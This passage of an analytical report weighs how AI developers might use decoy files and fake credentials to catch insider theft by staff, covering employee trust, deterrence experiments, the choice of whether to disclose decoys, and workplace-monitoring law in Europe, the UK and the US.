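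The result could apply only to decoys that staff know about. A researcher who has never heard of them cannot feel that they relieve her of responsibility for her conduct. Telling staff that decoys exist is therefore less clearly good for morale, although keeping them secret also does harm when someone finds out.

### The 2012 argument about leakers

People have worried about how decoys affect trust for at least as long as the US government has funded decoy research. In 2010, after WikiLeaks published large numbers of secret documents, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program on insider threats. It funded work by Salvatore Stolfo, of the Columbia group, on what he called "fog computing", which involved hiding valuable documents among fakes and tracking who opened or moved the fakes.

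Shachtman (2012), in *Feds Look to Fight Leaks with 'Fog of Disinformation'*, warned that decoy documents could undermine trust among the people who keep the nation's secrets. He offered no evidence, and none was available. Presumably he was concerned that intelligence analysts rely on documents written by people they have never met, and that decoys would make some of those documents false.

Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, made a different objection in the same article. He thought the program assumed that everything classified deserved to be and that leaks happened at random, and he considered both assumptions unlikely. He said the government would do better to have fewer secrets. Aftergood did not mention trust, but his point bears on it because employees are more likely to accept traps around material that would do harm if it leaked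 than around a slide deck that somebody marked confidential out of habit.

The Columbia researchers defended their hidden beacons by saying they were aimed at "insiders who should have no expectation of privacy on a system they violate". This defense fails when an analyst opens a decoy while doing her job, because the beacon reports her even though she has violated nothing. When Shachtman asked Stolfo about the Pentagon's plans, Stolfo replied that he was doing basic research and that military uses were not his area of expertise.

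Shachtman also noticed that security professionals change what they search for after major events, as many did after the September 11 attacks. At an AI developer, half the research staff might look through old experiments on a technique after a rival releases a strong model that uses it. Decoys in those folders would raise suspicion about many people in the same week, when they were working hardest.

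### What a decoy leaves alone

Decoys have an advantage over most other ways of looking for insiders because they record nothing about anyone who leaves them alone. An employee can write to her doctor, complain about her manager or look for another job, and a fake key in a folder she never opens will record none of it.

For comparison, OpenAI reportedly uses a tool to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information, OpenAI's security team gives the tool a news article about the company's internal affairs. The tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, looks for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

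A search like that may cover everybody's messages to find one person. With decoys, about 98% of the honest staff in the earlier example would have noticed nothing all year. If people most dislike the loss of privacy, as the correlation of 0.34 suggests, a developer that replaced message searches with decoys might improve morale. But that correlation comes from only four samples, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

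The privacy advantage of decoys over monitoring is smaller in practice than in principle. A beacon or a fake credential can work without monitoring anyone, but a decoy checkpoint depends on a storage log that records every file everyone reads. To judge an alert fairly, the security team also has to look at what else the person did that day. Few developers are likely to replace monitoring with decoys. Anthropic, for instance, already plans to have AI search its development logs for threats, and adding decoys to a system like that would not protect anyone's privacy.

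People can also object to being deceived, not just to being watched. People at GoDaddy and Santa Cruz were angry that their employer had lied to them, and nobody complained that the security team had read their email. Message searches are intrusive but involve no lie, so an employee who cares mainly about honesty might prefer them to decoys.

### Reading, sharing and believing

Mistrust about files can do more harm in a research organization than in a payroll department, where each clerk needs only a few files. Researchers depend more on reading work that nobody assigned them, sharing unfinished results, and believing what colleagues have written.

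The best evidence on how observation affects this kind of behavior comes from a field experiment in a Chinese factory. *Transparency Paradox* found that workers under observation hid what they were doing through codes and other inefficient means. Giving groups of workers a modest amount of privacy produced a lasting improvement in their performance, apparently in part because it let them experiment and make small improvements that broke the rules. Assembly work is very different from AI research, but trying things that might not work is a much larger part of a researcher's job.

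Researchers who distrust shared storage could respond by keeping results in private folders and sending them only to friends. That would hurt both research and security, because copies of valuable files would sit in places that the security team watches less closely. Others might stop looking at other teams' work. The harm would be hard to see. If 30 of the 3,000 staff each repeated one experiment a year because they did not want to search for the old one, and each repeat used 256 chips for a week, the developer would spend about $2.6 million a year on results it already had.

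The number of alerts would fall at the same time. A security team could easily conclude that its decoys were better placed when people had actually stopped exploring. It would have to ask staff to find out which had happened. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) studied how a phishing campaign affected employees' opinions of the campaign, their stress and their confidence in their own abilities. A developer could ask its staff about the same things before and after introducing decoys, and also ask how often they read other teams' files.

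Decoys can weaken researchers' trust in internal results, even when few files are fake. The Santa Cruz security chief worried that one fake health alert would make people doubt real ones. A researcher who learns that the promising result she found last week was a decoy may likewise doubt the next one. In a store with 50 decoys among 10,000 files, mistaken results probably outnumber decoys, but she can ask the author of a mistaken result about it and expect an honest answer. The decoy checkpoint described earlier has a real colleague's name on it. If she asks him how he trained the model, he must either lie to her or reveal the decoy.

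Fake results can contaminate real research, and their effect on trust is another reason to avoid them. A developer that limits its decoys to credentials, empty accounts and similar bait can truthfully tell its researchers that every result in shared storage is somebody's real work. But it would lose the decoys best suited to catching someone who steals ideas.

### Could lost trust create thieves?

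Mistrust would be a security problem as well as a management problem if it made loyal employees disloyal. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have studied this possibility for years. They focus on perceived organizational support, which is how much employees believe their organization values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) examined three cases in which disgruntled insiders deliberately did harm. All three felt poorly supported by their organization. Two were disengaged from their jobs, but only one got on badly with colleagues. The researchers then surveyed people who worked on insider threats at 23 organizations. Each estimated, on five-point scales, how supported employees felt and how often employees stole information or sabotaged systems. Organizations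 that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misbehavior (95% range 0.41 to 2.71 points).

This evidence is thin. The 23 organizations were not a random sample, and only about five respondents answered every question. The same person estimated both quantities, so someone with a low opinion of their employer could have rated it poorly on both. Even if the relationship is real, theft may make an organization less supportive instead of the other way around. Moore and colleagues caution against generalizing from the survey.

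They also built a simulation that helps in thinking about what decoys would have to achieve. It represents an organization of about 1,000 people, some 150 of whom are disgruntled. Each year 0.2% of the disgruntled employees attack, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. When the researchers made employees 50% slower to become dissatisfied and 50% quicker to recover, the number of incidents fell by half.

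Decoys can be added to this picture with a little algebra. If they stop a share s of incidents but also increase the number of disgruntled people by a fraction x, the total stays the same when:

(1 + x)(1 − s) = 1, or x = s / (1 − s)

Decoys that stop 30% of incidents would do more harm than good only if they increased the number of disgruntled people by more than 43%, or about 64 people. That seems unlikely. If decoys stop only 10% of incidents, an increase of 11%, or about 17 people, would cancel the benefit. At the rate assumed earlier, about 20 honest people out of 1,000 would open a decoy every year. If the security team treated them so badly that four of these people a year became bitter and stayed at the company, the benefit of decoys that stop 10% of incidents would be gone in a little over four years.

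The calculation assumes that people who are angry about decoys are as dangerous as other disgruntled employees, an assumption nobody has tested. It also leaves out any thieves whom decoys deter. But it does show that weak decoys carry the greater risk to security, because they can annoy as many honest people as good decoys do while stopping fewer thieves.

In a later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, the Carnegie Mellon group calls controls and monitoring essential but warns that relying on them alone can destroy goodwill. According to the article, most insiders who do harm start out loyal and may turn against an organization that mishandles a stressful period in their lives. In a follow-up survey, people who run insider-risk programs reported significant worry that heavy-handed controls would reduce trust, productivity and the retention of valued staff.

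The article recommends pairing each control with a measure that offsets its drawbacks, such as a confidential way to complain about sanctions, or a rule that investigators look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. For decoys, that could mean letting researchers appeal to someone outside the security team and giving research staff a say in which kinds of bait are off limits. Neither measure requires the company to reveal where any decoy is. Thiel and colleagues' experiment supports the general approach, since fair treatment reduced cheating among monitored people.

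## Should staff be told that decoys are in use?

An AI developer can tell its staff that it uses decoys without saying where they are. Whether it should do so depends largely on how thieves would react to knowing. In two experiments, people who knew about decoys still set them off, but neither tested employees stealing from their own workplace.

### Four choices

A developer can keep its decoys completely secret, give staff general notice, tell only staff representatives or a review board, or tell people afterward. The entries in this table are judgments, since nobody has compared the four options in a real company.

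| Choice | Detection | Deterrence | False alarms | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete secrecy | Highest at first, because thieves are off their guard | None | Staff test stray keys without suspecting a decoy | Unaffected until staff find out, then probably worst |
| General notice | Lower for thieves who become more careful | Some, of unknown size | Fewer from staff who report a key instead of testing it, more from staff who hunt for decoys | Some discomfort now, less of a shock later |
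| Representatives or board only | Same as secrecy, unless a member talks | None | Fewer, if the board rejects bait that would trap honest people | Better than secrecy, if staff trust the board |
| Disclosure afterward | Same as secrecy until the first disclosure | None until then | Fewer repeats by the same person | Depends on how soon and how politely people hear |

Decoys are hard to keep completely secret. In the earlier example of a developer with 3,000 staff, about 60 honest people open a decoy every year. If the security team asks each of them about it and each tells two colleagues, 180 people will know about the decoys within a year. Companies also publish their plans, as Anthropic did in 2024 for honeypots with fake model weights.

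A review board might consist of a lawyer, someone from human resources and a few researchers elected by their colleagues. It could decide which kinds of bait are acceptable and check how the security team handled past alerts without learning where the decoys are. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* summarizes US government advice that would suit such a board, including consulting lawyers on privacy and employment law and sharing personal information only with people who need it. But an elected researcher would have to keep the use of decoys secret from the people who elected her, and they might feel she had deceived them too.

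An organization can notify one person afterward or notify everyone. The hospital that emailed snooping staff on the night of the access notified them individually, and very few snooped again. A developer could similarly tell someone who opens a decoy file that it noticed the access, without revealing that the file was fake. Sending such a message after someone uses a decoy credential would be a bad idea, because it would alert a thief, who could then destroy evidence.

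A developer could also publish yearly figures, such as "60 people opened decoys, and we closed 59 cases after a short conversation". This would tell staff that decoys exist, so it would amount to giving general notice a year late. Staff at most developers will probably learn about decoys eventually, either from an announcement or by discovering them.

The right choice also depends on what the decoys are for. Zorz explains that the CISA guidance lists three goals: detecting intruders, making their work harder, and observing them to gather intelligence. Observation requires a target who suspects nothing. Telling staff about the decoys may help with the second goal, since a thief who has to check whether each file is real works more slowly.

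### How much deterrence is enough

Notice can be worthwhile even if it makes decoys worse at catching thieves. Suppose secret decoys catch a share q of thieves, announced decoys catch a smaller share r, and notice deters a share D of would-be thieves from trying. Fewer thieves then get away with it under notice if:

(1 − D)(1 − r) < 1 − q

If notice reduces the share of thieves caught from 50% to 30%, it has to deter at least 29% of them to make up for the loss. If it reduces the share from 10% to 5%, deterring a little over 5% is enough. A developer whose main worry is traitors is probably closer to the second case, because its decoys catch few of them even without notice.

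Telling staff about decoys may change how a thief steals without preventing the theft, so the formula should not treat a deterred thief as harmless. Someone who hears about decoys may take only files from their own project, or memorize a training recipe instead of copying it.

### Bankers who knew about the fakes

The experiment closest to office conditions studied people misusing data they were allowed to see. Students played bankers who approved loans for a commission, but could earn a larger one by misusing the bank's data and referring the customer to a private lender. Shabtai and colleagues added honeytokens, which were fake loan requests that promised large commissions, to the list of requests. They told some participants in advance that the database contained honeytokens and that someone would monitor these for improper behavior. According to *Behavioral study of users when interacting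 with active honeytokens*, the warning unexpectedly made no difference to participants' behavior.

The fakes seem to have worked well. *WiP* reports that when fakes made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected 100% of the loans that students referred to the private lender. The fakes alone couldn't have revealed every loan, because some referrals could involve only genuine customers. The figure more likely means that everyone who diverted loans diverted at least one fake.

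Such a result is plausible with so many fakes. If a fifth of the requests are fake and students can't tell which, a student who diverts k requests has a 1 − 0.8ᵏ chance of hitting at least one fake. That is 49% for three requests and 89% for ten, and the temptation of a large commission would raise the chance further. In a checkpoint store with 50 decoys among 10,000 files, only 0.5% of the files are fake, so a warning gives a thief there much less reason to fear being caught.

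The finding is good evidence that people do not automatically become careful when they hear about decoys, but weaker evidence that warnings never deter anyone, because an experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. For example, if a warning reduces the share of people who cheat from 40% to 30%, a study with 50 people in each group has only about an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

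The stakes matter too. Suppose a thief gains G if nobody catches them and loses C if somebody does. If they care only about the expected result, they will steal when they think the chance of being caught is below:

G / (G + C)

A student who would gain $5 by cheating and lose $5 if caught can expect to profit whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. An engineer who could sell a checkpoint for $1 million, but who values their career and freedom at $9 million, can expect to profit only if the chance is below 10%. A notice that raises the perceived chance from 5% to 15% would therefore stop the engineer but not the student.

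Real thieves can also be harder to deter than students. Some may act out of anger or because a foreign government is threatening their family. Others will believe, perhaps correctly, that they can recognize any decoy near their own work. The students couldn't recognize the fakes, so the only sure way to avoid them was not to cheat.

Another experiment did find that the prospect of detection made people more honest. *Honesty Nudges*, a working paper, used ten rounds of an online "mind game", in which players can lie about a choice they made only in their heads. Reminding players to do the right thing increased honesty, and also telling them that a person's dishonesty could be assessed increased it further. The messages worked about equally well whether they appeared before the first round or after the fifth. This suggests that a developer that already has secret decoys could still benefit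 from announcing them. But lying in a short game is very different from planning a theft, and the messages did not mention traps.

### Attackers who expected deception

The most detailed evidence on how telling people about decoys affects them comes from professional red teamers, whom organizations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment that varied both whether a network contained decoys and whether the attackers knew it might.

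Each red teamer worked alone on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For half of the participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered network scans much like real machines but rejected every login and attack. Some participants' instructions included a sentence saying that there might be deception on the network. The task was to learn as much as possible about valuable targets without spoiling later operations.

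In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed 123 participants in four groups of 28 to 35. The table compares the two groups that faced decoys.

| Measure | Not told about deception | Told about deception |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first decoy alert | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Average number of decoy alerts | 12,090 | 19,668 |
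| People who tried to log in to a decoy, directly or with an attack tool | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Average detected attacks on real machines with one well-known exploit | 2.9 | 0.9 |

People who knew about the deception set off a decoy sooner and caused more alerts. They also made the fewest attacks on real machines with that exploit, while the two groups without decoys averaged almost four such attacks. The alert totals look enormous because each packet of data sent to a decoy counts as an alert, and a tool that scans the whole network sends thousands.

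Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning sent people hunting for the deception, partly because its wording was vague. One participant admitted wasting a lot of time looking for it. In an earlier pilot study, participants who were told specifically to expect decoy systems started more slowly. A developer that wants a thief to hesitate might therefore do better to mention decoys outright than to hint at "additional security measures".

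Only one participant correctly identified any decoys. That participant had read the warning and also mistook several real machines for decoys. The participant reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Some participants read the warning but faced no decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on this group, although some members blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. The experiment therefore gives little support for announcing decoys without planting any.

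For a research organization, the login result may be the most important. Telling people about the decoys cut the share who tried to log in to one from 73% to 37%. The researchers think the warned group had made less progress, since its members kept setting off other decoy alerts. But the drop could also mean that warned attackers avoided the step most likely to expose them. That would matter to an organization that wants few false alarms, because it would rely mainly on login alerts.

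In the earlier example, 30% of malicious staff and 0.05% of honest staff used a decoy credential, and about 38% of the people flagged were malicious. If telling staff about the decoys cut the share of malicious staff who used one to 15% and changed nothing else, 23% of those flagged would be malicious. But it would probably also stop some honest engineers from testing keys they find. If the share of honest staff who used a decoy fell to 0.02%, about 43% of those flagged would be malicious, slightly more than before, but the decoys would catch only half as many malicious staff.

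### Why an employee might react differently

A red teamer who is new to a network has to scan it, and the scan touches decoys even if the red teamer expects them. An employee, by contrast, already knows where the real files are. Telling staff about decoys gives a malicious insider another reason to take only the files they know are real, and months to ask colleagues about anything unfamiliar.

The employee also has more to lose by hunting. The red teamers worked on a simulated network and faced no consequences for setting off an alert. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that real consequences would probably change how attackers behave and give them a realistic motive to avoid decoys. A traitor who has heard about decoys may well become more cautious, even though the red teamers became less cautious.

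Half the machines in the decoy groups were fake, so it was reasonable to suspect all of them. A developer's staff could learn from experience that nearly everything in shared storage is real. They would probably also hear about decoys only once, during their first week, and then rarely think about them. This would weaken both the deterrent and the caution.

The experiment does suggest that masqueraders may set off decoys even if they have learned from a company's public notice that it uses them. Someone with a stolen password has to explore an unfamiliar system, much as the red teamers did.

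### What British organizations do

In a pilot by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, 90% of organizations preferred not to advertise that they used decoys and similar tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the centre also pointed to evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company is running honeypots, which can help the defenders.

This is a reason for more organizations to consider announcing decoys, but it concerns outside attackers. A criminal gang that loses confidence can move on to another company, while a traitor has only one employer to steal from and must either give up or find a safer way to steal. Lower confidence also may not lead to fewer thefts.

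A developer can't really tell only its staff or only outsiders that it uses decoys. A public announcement also reaches staff, and a notice to 3,000 employees will soon reach outsiders through former staff, job interviews or a screenshot.

### Would honest staff become too careful?

One objection to telling staff about decoys is that honest researchers would avoid useful files or report every odd one to the security team. No study seems to have measured either reaction in a workplace. Both could happen, though, since some of the professional red teamers saw deception where there was none.

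Too many reports would be a nuisance but manageable. If each of 3,000 staff reported one strange file a year and each report took 15 minutes to handle, the reports would take 750 hours a year, less than half of one person's working year. Avoidance could cost far more. In the earlier example, researchers repeated experiments at a cost of about $2.6 million a year.

The developer can reduce both problems through what it says. Staff who know only that "some files are fake" have reason to doubt all of them. A better notice might read:

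> We plant decoys in our systems to detect theft. Opening one is not misconduct. Research results and safety reports are never decoys. If you find a password or key that isn't yours, report it and don't try it.

The last instruction works because it is right whether the key is real or fake, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which she has found. A real key in a shared file is a security problem that somebody should fix, and testing the key doesn't help. The developer also gets fewer of the alerts that are hardest to explain innocently.

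A traitor can infer from the promise not to fake research results that no training recipe in shared storage is a trap. A developer that has already decided not to fake results loses nothing further by saying so. The developer should make the promise only if it intends to keep it, because a single fake recipe would discredit the whole notice.

Security staff should not reveal whether a reported file is a decoy. If they reply "well done, that was a decoy", a traitor can test a file by reporting it before stealing it. Staff can instead send a standard reply to every report, such as "thanks, we'll deal with it, please don't use the key". They should also be slow to remove the reported key, or replace real and fake keys equally fast, so that the timing doesn't reveal which kind it was.

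Staff hunting for decoys may be a bigger problem than staff avoiding files, since AI developers employ many people who enjoy puzzles. If 5% of the 3,000 staff responded to the notice by looking for decoys and each opened one, they would add about 150 false alarms a year to the usual 60. The share of flagged people who are malicious would fall from 2.4% to 0.7%. Alerts that require someone to use a credential would be less affected, provided that the hunters follow the instruction not to try keys.

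Telling staff about decoys could also make some of them behave worse, as monitoring did in Thiel and colleagues' experiment. Respectful wording might limit this effect, so the notice should reassure honest staff before it warns thieves.

### What the law requires

In many places a developer must tell staff something about monitoring, whatever it thinks about deterrence. The rules below cover cameras, messages and logs. None was written with decoys in mind, and no court appears to have ruled on how they apply to a decoy program.

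**Europe.** The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life at work, and courts in its member states must apply that protection in disputes with private employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded a sales engineer's online messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of the account. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by 11 votes to 6. The company had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had told him in advance that it might monitor his messages and how extensive the monitoring would be.

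In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court reached the opposite result. A supermarket was losing stock worth up to about €25,000 a month. Its manager told staff about new cameras but not about others hidden near the checkouts, which filmed employees stealing. The court accepted the hidden cameras, 14 votes to 3, because the employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, filmed an area open to the public and stopped after ten days. It added that slight suspicion alone would not be enough.

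Rippling's test in Dublin resembles the supermarket's cameras, since the company already suspected someone and had to watch only briefly. Permanent decoys across a research store are harder to defend on that basis, because they run for years and the developer suspects nobody in particular, though they record much less than a camera does. A court might also treat the decoy and the log separately. Staff may know that their employer logs every file they open but not that it tests them with fakes, and it is unclear whether telling them about the log alone would be enough.

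Some countries also give staff representatives a say in workplace monitoring. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs its agreement before introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior. A log of who opened a decoy could well count as such a system, in which case telling representatives would be required rather than one of four options.

In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK data protection regulator expects employers to tell staff what they monitor and why. It allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as to detect suspected crime or gross misconduct, and expects senior managers to authorize it. For example, a company with good evidence that someone is selling its designs might secretly monitor access to those designs for two weeks, but it would struggle to justify secretly monitoring all staff indefinitely as a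 precaution.

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organization that needs to use personal data to prevent or detect crime no longer has to weigh its interest against the individual's in the usual way. But organizations still have a general duty to tell people how their data is used, so the act does not let employers keep decoy logs secret whenever they choose.

Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor email, phone calls or internet use have had to notify new staff in writing and get their acknowledgment. They must also post the notice where employees can see it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

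The required wording is broad, warning staff that monitoring may happen "at any and all times and by any lawful means". Suppose a new engineer signs this notice and a year later opens a decoy document whose beacon contacts a server. Her employer has probably complied with the law, even though the notice never mentioned decoys. It is less certain that the law covers a storage log that records only which internal files she reads. Either way, the notice will deter few thieves if people sign it in their first week and then forget it.

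**California**, where many AI developers are based, requires large employers to tell staff what kinds of personal information they collect and why. Regulations finalized in 2025 will also require employers, from January 1, 2027, to give notice before they use automated technology in place of human judgment for decisions such as suspension and dismissal. Like SB 947, the rule is more likely to cover an AI agent's verdict on an alert than an alert that a person investigates.

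Lawyers should therefore review a decoy program before it starts. According to an entry from a US government catalog of security controls, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, an organization may need to consult its general counsel before deploying decoys, depending on how it uses them. A general notice that mentions decoys would settle many of the lawyers' doubts, since most arise only if staff did not know about the decoys. It would not replace a works council's agreement or justify collecting more data than the decoys need.
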